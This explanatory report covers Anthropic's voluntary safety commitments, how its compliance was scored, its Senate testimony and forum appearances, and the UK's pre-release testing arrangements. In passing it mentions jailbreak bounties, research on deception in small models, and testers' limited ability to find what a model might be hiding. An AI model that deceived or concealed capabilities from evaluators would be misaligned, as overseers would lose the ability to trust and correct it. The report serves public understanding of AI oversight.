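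Anthropic also promised to continue research on interpretability, already one of its specialities, and on making models harder to misuse. The commitment did not require a company to hold back a model that did badly in the tests. Anthropic addressed this two months later in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic agreed to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. This wording was loose, but the commitment also included a firmer promise to establish or join a forum where companies could develop shared safety standards.

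The commitment on model weights was more specific. Anthropic had to treat the weights of unreleased models covered by the commitment as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. This was a safety measure, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company with valuable software had good commercial reasons to do this anyway.

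Anthropic also agreed to reward outsiders for finding and responsibly reporting weaknesses in its systems. It could offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

The watermarking commitment required nothing of Anthropic in practice, because Claude produced text and the commitment covered only audio and images. Companies promised to develop ways of marking such material when it was AI-generated, and tools to let people check whether a company's system had made a particular item.

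The public reporting commitment required much more. For each significant new model in scope, Anthropic had to publish a report covering the model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, its results in safety evaluations and adversarial tests, and its effects on fairness and bias. A company could withhold details about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This commitment was the easiest for outsiders to check, because they could read the report.

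The commitment on societal risks was the vaguest, and it is hard to say what would break it. Companies agreed "generally" to advance safety research and privacy, protect children, and empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a product.

Finally, Anthropic promised to develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks. It also promised to support education and training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand AI. The first part was an odd concession for a government to seek, because building frontier models was already Anthropic's business.

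### The Frontier Model Forum

Days later, still in July, the four companies from the May meeting founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association and the kind of forum they had just promised to establish or join. Amazon and Meta became members in May 2024.

Setting up an organisation with three competitors takes more than a few days, so the companies had presumably been planning the Forum while officials were still negotiating the commitments. If so, the White House may have asked for a forum partly because the companies were already setting one up.

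Wang and colleagues note that the Forum has published technical reports intended in part to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations beyond its formal members. Companies have good reason to keep some of these exchanges private, since a detailed description of how to defeat a safeguard would also help attackers. But outsiders can therefore verify a company's membership much more easily than they can find out what it tells other members.

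### How Anthropic scored

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to measure whether companies had kept the commitments. They covered 16 companies: the seven from July 2023, the eight from September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator.

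The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gave a company a point if they found enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. A zero could mean that the company had not done it, or had done it without publishing the evidence.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic was second with 24, or 80%, followed by Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53%.

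| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Average for all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Weight security | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |

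Anthropic received its four watermarking points by default because the researchers gave them to companies whose models made no audio or images. This is also why the average is so high. Without those indicators, Anthropic has 20 points out of 26, or 77%, almost the same as the overall score of Google, which did have audio and images to mark. Anthropic still did well, but the default points account for most of its lead over Google.

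The paper gives two averages for weight security because it scores Palantir in two ways. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks by default because the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models, and the average is 22.9%. The abstract counts Palantir among 11 companies with zero, which lowers the average to 17%. The lower figure better reflects how little companies had disclosed. Without Palantir, the average is just under 18%.

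Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did under 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Only Anthropic's documents, specifically its RSP, showed that the company had an insider-threat programme.

Some of the scoring is debatable. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for red-teaming that covered all the listed dangers. For Anthropic, the researchers cited tests on national security, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on trust and safety. They denied Amazon the same point because they found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Their explanation for Anthropic's point does not cover the whole list either. The point may still be justified, because Anthropic had published results on autonomous replication, which the researchers credited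 under public reporting.

The bug bounty indicators were stricter than the promise. Each company had promised either to offer rewards or to include AI in an existing programme, and the researchers gave one point for each. Amazon, Google and Meta therefore received half marks for doing one of the two, which was all they had promised. Anthropic received both points for the same 2024 announcement.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest. Because the scoring left so much room for judgement, the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. Anthropic's eight-point lead over the average company is harder to attribute to a few borderline decisions.

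### The six points Anthropic missed

The researchers did not find enough evidence that Anthropic had:

- limited access to model weights to the staff who needed it
- empowered its trust and safety team
- advanced privacy
- supported research on frontier AI for society's greatest challenges
- supported AI education and training for students and workers
- helped citizens understand AI

The missing point on access to weights is probably the most serious for safety. Anthropic's RSP described tools for managing access, but Wang and colleagues found no specific statement that the company used them to restrict access to the weights. Anthropic may have done so without documenting it. A later edition of its transparency page, Anthropic (2025), describes two-party controls on its models, with access checks for each user.

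The privacy point may also have depended on what companies had documented. OpenAI earned it with consumer documentation about how it tried to minimise personal information in training and in its models' output. The researchers recorded no relevant evidence for Anthropic. Anthropic missed the point for empowering trust and safety teams, as did every other company except Google and Inflection.

Anthropic scored zero on the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges. It offered courses on using Claude, but the researchers did not consider them aimed at students, workers or a wide audience. It had also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to consult about 1,000 Americans on a set of principles for an AI system. The researchers judged that this did not improve citizens' understanding of AI, and no company earned that point.

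Anthropic has since done more in this area. In August 2025 its transparency page mostly cited customers, such as Pfizer, which was using Claude to look for cancer treatments. Wang and colleagues had refused to give Amazon credit for commercial services of that kind. By July 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility. It had also started Claude Corps, a fellowship programme with an initial $150 million that will train 1,000 people early in their careers and place them with nonprofits for a year. Another partnership offers AI tools and training to more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries.

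On this evidence, Anthropic would probably get the points for research and education in a new assessment, bringing its total to 26 out of 30 if nothing else changed. Assessors would also need to reconsider the watermarking points, because Claude can now produce speech. The commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so Anthropic may still have no obligation to watermark, but it can no longer give the reason that it produces no audio.

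### Why the scores can't show that the promises worked

A high score means that a company's published practices matched its promises, but it does not show that the promises changed the company's behavior. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had made the commitments, and had no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. They acknowledge this difficulty and recommend that signatories of future commitments publish reports on what they did and whether their conduct changed as a result.

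Anthropic clearly earned some of its points for earlier decisions. The evidence for its external red-teaming included its participation in the DEF CON challenge, which it had agreed to before the May meeting. It had also been doing safety research well before July. A company can do well on such a test if the commitments it signs describe work it already does.

The day before the signing, a White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo for the companies in some cases, though FedScoop's report of the call does not identify any. For Anthropic, the best candidate is probably the bug bounty. The study cites an invitation-only programme for finding safety flaws, which Anthropic expanded in 2024 to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. This came after the commitment and fulfilled it, but software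 companies often run bug bounties, so Anthropic might have started one anyway.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum also proves little. Its six members were the six highest scorers, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. But the researchers accepted Forum membership as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, which are worth 6.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the gap. Much of the rest may reflect which companies joined, since the members included the largest developers, while several of the others did little or no frontier model development and had less to report.

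The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69.0%, than those that signed in September, which averaged 44.6%. The July group had two more months to act, but both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers' cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That is plausible because officials had negotiated the original text with those companies.

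For a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*, six of the original seven companies told Melissa Heikkilä what they had done. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information and on reporting. Her findings broadly agree with the later scores, but they also depended on what companies chose to disclose.

### The removal from Anthropic's website

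Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for keeping a public web page that linked its practices to its various commitments. In March 2025, Anthropic removed its 2023 White House commitments from that page. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had noticed the change. The deleted commitments included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic left in place its separate commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images, which also dated from the Biden administration.

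The timing made it reasonable to suspect that Anthropic had dropped the promises to please the new administration. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and issued one calling for AI "free from ideological bias", and several technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites.

Jack Clark replied to the Midas Project that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that Anthropic was working on a fix. He also wrote, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional, though in the quoted remarks he doesn't explain how it happened.

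By 28 August 2025, Anthropic had restored the promises to the page, listing them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. This supports Clark's statement that the company still accepted them, but it does not explain why they had disappeared.

The Anthropic page, as updated on 23 July 2026, still describes work on most of the subjects covered by the eight promises. The notes under each practice name related commitments, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but not the 2023 White House promises. The August 2025 edition also left the White House promises out of its notes but included them in the list at the end, so the omission is not a sign that Anthropic has withdrawn from them. It does make it hard to trace a practice back to what the company promised in July 2023.

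The episode showed that voluntary commitments have a practical weakness, since a company can remove one from its website without telling anyone. In this case, a small outside group had to notice the removal. The White House still had the original text, but no official was responsible for asking Anthropic whether it was keeping its commitments.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time had come for binding regulation. He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which American regulators can ground for safety reasons. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

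Much of Amodei's proposal would turn parts of the 2023 commitments into law. Companies had already promised to test for biological and cyber risks, protect model weights and share information about dangers. They would also have to meet security standards and promptly report serious incidents. The main addition is that the government could stop a release, a power nobody had under the commitments. Amodei wants to limit that power to the four listed dangers and protect companies from arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. His testing proposal does not cover the promises on bias, watermarking or public education.

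He says he did not seek such rules earlier because nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 about what form the risks would take. A detailed law might have forced companies to spend their time on useless requirements while missing the real dangers. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own RSP, he says. If a company sets rigid requirements for future models, he writes, the requirements that matter very little may well take up 95% of its compliance work. A company can revise its own policy when that happens, but changing a law is much harder.

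Anthropic therefore favoured transparency first, and in 2025 it supported California and New York laws requiring it. Amodei now thinks the evidence justifies going further. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he believes proved that AI had become strategically important to governments. He welcomed a 2026 executive order from the Trump administration as a move in the same direction, but wanted more.

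The argument for delay is strongest for detailed technical standards and weaker for basic accountability. Testing methods were immature in 2023, and a law that fixed them in place could have become outdated. But without predicting which dangers would matter most, Congress could have required each company to report every year on how it had carried out its promises. Such reports would have answered some of the questions that Wang and colleagues later had to investigate using scattered public documents.

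Amodei's other defence is that it was hard at the time to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. That may be a fair description of Congress, but it fits the Biden White House less well. The administration wrote in the July 2023 document containing Anthropic's promises that managing the risks of AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

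## Anthropic before the Senate in 2023

At a public Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, four days after signing the White House commitments, Dario Amodei asked for some of them to be made compulsory. Anthropic also took part in two of that year's AI Insight Forums, which were closed meetings with senators. Its co-founder Jack Clark attended the first, on 13 September, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, attended the eighth, on 6 December. The company's written requests became less specific between July, when Amodei called for a law requiring models to pass safety tests before release, and December, when Kaplan's statement contained no specific request to Congress.

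### Amodei's forecast on biological weapons

The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the July hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Amodei testified alongside two professors: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who studies how people can keep control of AI. All three spoke under oath. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

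In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by how soon they would arrive. He described bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy as already present, and loss of control over autonomous systems as more distant and hard to make policy for. He wanted senators to concentrate on the next two to three years, when AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology.

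Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and the researchers examined whether AI could supply it. They found that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if nobody added safeguards. Late in the hearing he gave the date as 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

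The forecast relied on extrapolation. Amodei measured an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates imply that power would grow about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. This was a good reason to expect much stronger models, but it does not show how strong a model has to be to complete the missing steps in making a weapon.

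Anthropic's detailed results might have helped with that question, but Amodei only outlined them and offered senators private briefings. He had an obvious reason to be discreet, since the details could help an attacker, but anyone without a briefing had to take much of the forecast on trust. Amodei pointed to similar concerns from Jason Matheny, a former White House official who by then ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Two months later, Matheny joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, so he is not an ideal independent source.

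### The case for compulsory testing

Amodei's most demanding proposal was a testing regime for new and more powerful models. Developers would test them for dangers, starting with those to national security, at regular points during training and again before release. He noted that Anthropic and other companies had just promised the White House to do such testing, and wrote that Congress could go further by requiring it for all models and setting standards they had to pass. He acknowledged that this might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development and that a slowdown might be necessary, but left that point out of his spoken opening statement.

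The proposal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later explanation that nobody in 2023 knew enough about the risks to write binding rules. In July 2023 he knew enough to tell senators which risks to test for first, and he wanted a legal requirement quickly. He warned them that the science of testing was at an early stage, so he may have wanted Congress to set up the regime and fill in the details later. Even so, he asked for more than the transparency rules Anthropic later favoured.

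He also asked Congress to fund the science, preferably through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, and the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would help a wider range of researchers study AI. Finally, he asked the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. As part of this, he wanted the government to hold frontier developers, including Anthropic, to strict cybersecurity standards.

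### How the senators and professors responded

The warning about biology got senators' attention, and the coverage reflected this, as in Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Blumenthal had read the testimony in advance and repeated its timetable in his opening remarks. He called the White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He also wanted a new agency and licences for companies doing high-risk AI work.

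Bengio and Russell supported both ideas. Bengio also wanted as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Russell proposed that regulators force a company to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He thought the threat of a recall would push companies to understand their own models, because a company that could not fix the fault might go out of business.

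Amodei agreed that regulators needed a way to recall models, since tests would sometimes miss a danger. He also supported mandatory incident reporting. But he told Hawley that he was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests. Anthropic therefore wanted much more regulation than existed, though somewhat less than the two academics did.

Amodei was closer to Bengio on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. He thought those released so far posed limited risks but that future ones could be very dangerous, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. The safety argument is serious, but acting on it would also have restricted Meta, which had released Llama 2 a week earlier, without affecting Anthropic's business of selling access to Claude.

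Hawley was more interested in who owned the companies. He asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and Amodei guessed a share in the "low double digits". Amodei said Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mostly about computer hardware. Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at present but that he could not speak about the future. Hawley told him that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology, and that control by a handful of companies and governments was a "huge, huge problem". Google's investment, which had probably done little to get Anthropic into the White House, counted against the company with Hawley.

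On the supply chain, Amodei mainly wanted to keep advanced technology from reaching the wrong people, whereas Hawley asked about banning components made in China. Amodei said he did not know much about that. Hawley also raised a newspaper report on Kenyan contractors who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent and sexual material for OpenAI. Amodei said he believed that more than 75% of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada. He also said that Constitutional AI reduced the need for such work, because one copy of a model could help train another.

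### Whether industry framed the questions

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyses this hearing and five others that the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The six hearings included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies serve the national interest. Leach argues that these beliefs made strict regulation look futile or un-American, and drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage.

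The paper gives the industry's share of witnesses as ten out of sixteen, which does not match its own list of 21. By that list's labels, eight witnesses belonged purely to the technology industry and another five had mixed or past ties to it. Leach classes Amodei as the only witness at the July hearing wholly from industry, with Bengio as a mixed case and Russell as an academic. The paper does not quote Amodei.

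Of the three beliefs, the one about national interest fits this hearing best. Amodei wrote that giving up AI in the United States would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values", and he presented supply chain policy as a way to keep the American lead. Hawley already largely agreed about China. The professors agreed only in part. Russell, who had visited China a month earlier, thought people had slightly overstated the threat it posed in AI, and Bengio wanted to agree on safety measures with Beijing.

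The claim about inevitability is harder to support. Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development as unrealistic, and Leach quotes him as evidence that senators would not consider slowing it. But Blumenthal was proposing licences at the time, and Amodei, the only industry witness, had accepted in writing that regulation might slow AI down. Amodei did not tell this hearing that limits were impossible or undesirable, whatever industry witnesses said at others.

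The evidence on benefits is also mixed. The most extravagant estimate, that AI with human-level abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, who also wanted some of the strictest rules. Leach quotes Blumenthal's closing remarks, in which he spoke of curing cancer and stopping climate change but correctly noted that the hearing had barely discussed such uses.

Amodei did try to direct attention to a future danger, which is close to what Leach objects to. But senators spent much of the hearing on current problems, including election deepfakes, phone scams with cloned voices, musicians' incomes and the Kenyan contractors. Leach's complaint is justified on the environment, because nobody at the hearing mentioned AI's energy use.

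### How the AI Insight Forums worked

Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought AI was too complicated for ordinary hearings. He and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, organised nine forums between September and December 2023. They called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and invited the guests, aiming for a mix of AI developers and users, hardware and software suppliers, academics, unions and civil rights groups.

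The hosts did not explain why they picked one company over another. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer spoke of needing people who build AI, sceptics from outside the industry and sceptics from inside it with technical experience. Anthropic could have qualified as a builder or an inside sceptic, and Schumer did not say which he had in mind.

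Reporters and the public could not attend. The hosts wanted an "unvarnished" discussion among people who seldom talked to each other. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct in private, but that nobody is then accountable for what they say. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses governments' AI policies, had written to Schumer in June to object to earlier closed briefings.

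Some senators disliked the arrangement too. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*) that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress should do it in public. She also complained that senators had to listen without asking questions. Hawley refused to attend and called the event "a giant cocktail party" for Big Tech, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Schumer responded to such criticism by saying that the group was balanced and included people from labour, civil rights and academia, according to Axios (2023).

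The forums had no power to write laws. Young told VentureBeat that the Senate's committees would stay "in the driver's seat", and after the last session Rounds said it was time for the committees to say what they wanted to take up. For a company seeking a particular law, the July hearing was in some ways the better opportunity, because Blumenthal and Hawley were preparing legislation. But far more senators attended the first forum. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) puts the number at more than 60, compared with five at the hearing.

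### Anthropic's share of the places

Clark was one of 22 main guests on 13 September. Altman, Nadella and Pichai all came, so Anthropic was the only company from the White House meeting in May that did not send its chief executive. The working group's list of participants links to written statements from the later forums but to none from this one. The public therefore has no record of what Clark told a majority of the Senate that is comparable to the full transcript of Amodei's exchange with Hawley about Google.

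The working group counted more than 150 experts across the nine forums. Its list has 174 entries for 169 people, because five attended twice. Nine of the entries are for colleagues who accompanied the main guests at the first forum.

| Organisation | Places | Forums |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5 | First (two people), workforce, elections, national security |
| Google | 4 | First (two people), high-impact uses, elections |
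| Meta | 3 | First (two people), elections |
| AFL-CIO (union federation) | 3 | First, innovation, risks |
| Anthropic | 2 | First, risks |
| OpenAI | 2 | First, risks |
| Brennan Center for Justice | 2 | Elections, national security |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | 2 | Innovation, privacy |
| UnidosUS (Latino civil rights group) | 2 | First (two people) |
| Amazon | 0 | None |

The figures exclude former executives, such as Bill Gates of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google. Unions held 16 places, and civil rights and other advocacy groups held roughly 25 to 30, depending on which organisations one includes. Anthropic held two places, just over 1% of the total and the same number as several nonprofits. Inflection and Amazon held none, although both had signed the White House commitments in July.

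Anthropic was better represented in the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, the subject closest to its own concerns. It and OpenAI were the only frontier developers among the 17 participants. Neither company took part in the forums on jobs, elections, privacy or copyright, though their products were relevant to all four. Either the hosts saw the two companies mainly as authorities on catastrophic risk, or the companies preferred to focus on it.

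### Kaplan at the forum on catastrophic risk

Fewer senators were attending by December. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that only two senators besides the four hosts came to any part of the eighth forum. The session lasted two hours, one on risks and one on solutions. Schumer opened by giving each participant up to thirty seconds to state the probability that AI would end in catastrophe.

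Russell told Miller afterwards that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Miller does not report Kaplan's answer. Zero would have been hard to reconcile with Kaplan's written statement, which said that safe AI might turn out to be easy but argued for preparing for worse outcomes.

Kaplan started the statement with scaling laws, and recalled that the computation used for the largest models had once grown tenfold a year. He saw room for much more growth, because training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. He conceded that almost everyone who has called their own work one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong.

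This raised worries that it may be hard to keep a system safe when it is nearly as intelligent and aware of its surroundings as its designers, and that rapid progress could upset employment, the economy and the balance of power within and between countries. Kaplan then repeated Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need frontier models, and its admission that such research could hasten the release of dangerous technology.

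The longest part of the statement described six areas of research:

- advancing interpretability, so that people might one day audit a model much as programmers review code
- using AI to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount
- training models to master the steps of a task instead of only reaching the right outcome
- tracing a model's answers back to its training data
- studying deception and strategic planning in small models
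- measuring effects on society

Kaplan thought training models on the steps of a task might be the most promising way to build safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond. He was more guarded about interpretability, which he called very difficult but possible. Senators would have learned a good deal about Anthropic's research from this part, but very little about what they could do themselves.

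He came closest to a policy proposal when he discussed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then less than three months old. He believed such company policies could be "a valuable prototype and test case" for regulation, and hoped other frontier developers would adopt them.

The idea has merit, because legislators can learn from a rule that somebody has already tried. But Kaplan did not say which parts of the policy should become law, who should check compliance, or what should happen to a developer with no such policy. He did not repeat Amodei's requests for compulsory tests, cybersecurity standards or money for NIST, nor the forecast that had alarmed senators in July. He mentioned biological weapons only as an example of misuse, and wrote that current systems posed no "imminent concern".

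Kaplan's emphasis differed markedly from Amodei's, but their statements were consistent, since both placed the serious danger a few years away. One possible reason for the change is that President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made some reporting compulsory, had made new legislation seem less urgent. Another is that Anthropic now had a policy of its own to promote. Kaplan may have made specific requests aloud, but the session was closed.

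### The May 2024 roadmap

The working group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for the Senate's committees. The roadmap includes proposals similar to several of the requests Amodei made at the July hearing.

| Amodei's request, July 2023 | The senators' recommendation, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fund NIST's work on measuring AI | Fund NIST's testing facilities and the US AI Safety Institute |
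| Fund the National AI Research Resource | Authorise it by passing the CREATE AI Act, and fund it |
| Keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from bad actors | Strengthen the agency that runs export controls, and study security features built into chips |
| Make frontier developers meet strict cybersecurity standards | Support the development of security standards |
| Require models to pass tests before release | Work out when testing before release should be compulsory |
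| Test models at regular points during training | No equivalent |

The senators endorsed both of Amodei's funding requests almost unchanged, but not the obligations he wanted for companies. They left committees to study whether to make testing compulsory. In the meantime, they encouraged companies not to release systems that failed industry standards, which was another voluntary measure.

Many others besides Anthropic wanted the money. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence, a figure from a national commission that Schmidt had chaired. Everyone at the second forum, which Anthropic did not attend, had agreed on investing at least as much as the commission recommended.

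Compulsory testing had less support. According to the working group, participants in the eighth forum disagreed widely about how dangerous AI was, and mostly agreed only that managing it would take more research and collaboration. With so little agreement, it would have been difficult to arrive at a rule that could keep a product off the market.

Some of the roadmap's language is nonetheless close to Anthropic's. The senators asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, with regular updates as research advances. Anthropic's scaling policy is based on the same general idea. The senators also wanted those rules to account for short-, medium- and long-term risks, the same three categories Amodei had used. The categories are too common to show that the senators took them from him, and the roadmap does not mention company scaling policies.

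The roadmap had no legal force. Committees still had to write bills, and Congress had to pass them and provide the money. Compulsory testing before release remained a proposal in June 2026, when Amodei asked for it again.

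## Anthropic at the Bletchley Park summit

The British government wanted its own staff to test Anthropic's new models before the public could use them. Neither the White House nor the Senate had obtained that kind of access in 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, raised the idea with Dario Amodei in May. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak announced an agreement on testing. Anthropic released its next major model four months later without letting the British government test it first.

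### The Downing Street meeting

Sunak met Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street on 24 May 2023. Their joint statement, published by the UK Government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". These risks were closer to Anthropic's own worries than those officials had listed for reporters before the White House meeting three weeks earlier. The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in initial funding, but the statement contains no promise of access to unreleased models.

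TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting. The executives and some of their advisers sat across the cabinet table from Sunak and his officials. After some polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the dangers of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that autumn and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release.

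The timing is odd, because the best-known declaration of that kind came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or people recalling the meeting more than a year later may have combined two conversations into one. If they did, the date of the access promise is also less certain.

Sunak made the promise public on 12 June in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He called Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic "the frontier labs" and said they would give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. Most of the speech was a pitch to investors. Sunak wanted Britain to be the best place to start a technology company and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and the arrangement with the three labs served both aims.

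The word "or" weakened the promise of "early or priority access" that Sunak announced. Early access presumably meant access before release, but a company could give officials priority access to a model already on sale and still claim to have kept the promise.

### What the government could see

Officials in Downing Street were still working out what they had been promised. TIME reports that they had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. The government might receive the model weights, which would let its researchers study a model's internal workings. It might run models on its own secure computers, where it could ask them about nuclear secrets. Or it might get only a link to a model on the company's computers, where employees could watch the tests.

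The British government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Anthropic gained another reason in July, when it made a promise to the White House on weight security that would have been hard to reconcile with giving Britain a copy.

Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. To prevent snooping, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. Testers agreed not to type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the government's testing body, told TIME that they could still examine a model's knowledge of biological weapons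 by asking about a harmless virus. A model that can give detailed experimental advice on a harmless virus can also give it on a dangerous one.

This is a sensible way to test a model's knowledge but a poor way to find out what it might be hiding. Irving said that researchers could do some of the experiments needed for that only inside the companies. Officials also learned from the negotiation how little leverage they had. They were reluctant to press the companies too hard because they needed their goodwill to test anything.

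### Forty industry guests, ten in the testing session

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped plan the summit, explained the invitation policy beforehand. Space at Bletchley Park was tight, and many start-ups and investors wanted to come. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* quoted him as saying that corporate guests would be limited to companies "building the most powerful models". Clifford denied that this was an attempt to shut out smaller companies, and said the purpose was to scrutinise those whose systems might be dangerous. (Sunak and Clifford both later took up roles at Anthropic, as ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) and openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* show.)

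The organisers ended up with about 150 people and a much looser rule for choosing them. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees includes 40 companies and industry bodies. Some trained large models, but the list also includes the chip designer Arm, the security firm Darktrace, Sony, and the trade association techUK. Anthropic is listed under its own name and was also a member of the Frontier Model Forum, which is listed separately. Safety organisations without a frontier model also attended, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for AI Safety. Anthropic's place on the list is therefore only slight evidence of what the British government thought of it.

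The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies that joined government leaders for the far more selective session on safety testing on 2 November: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The list counts Google and its London laboratory separately, so nine corporate groups took part. Ten countries and the European Union took part on the government side. China attended the summit and signed its main declaration, but neither its government nor the Chinese companies on the guest list, Alibaba and Tencent, joined the testing session.

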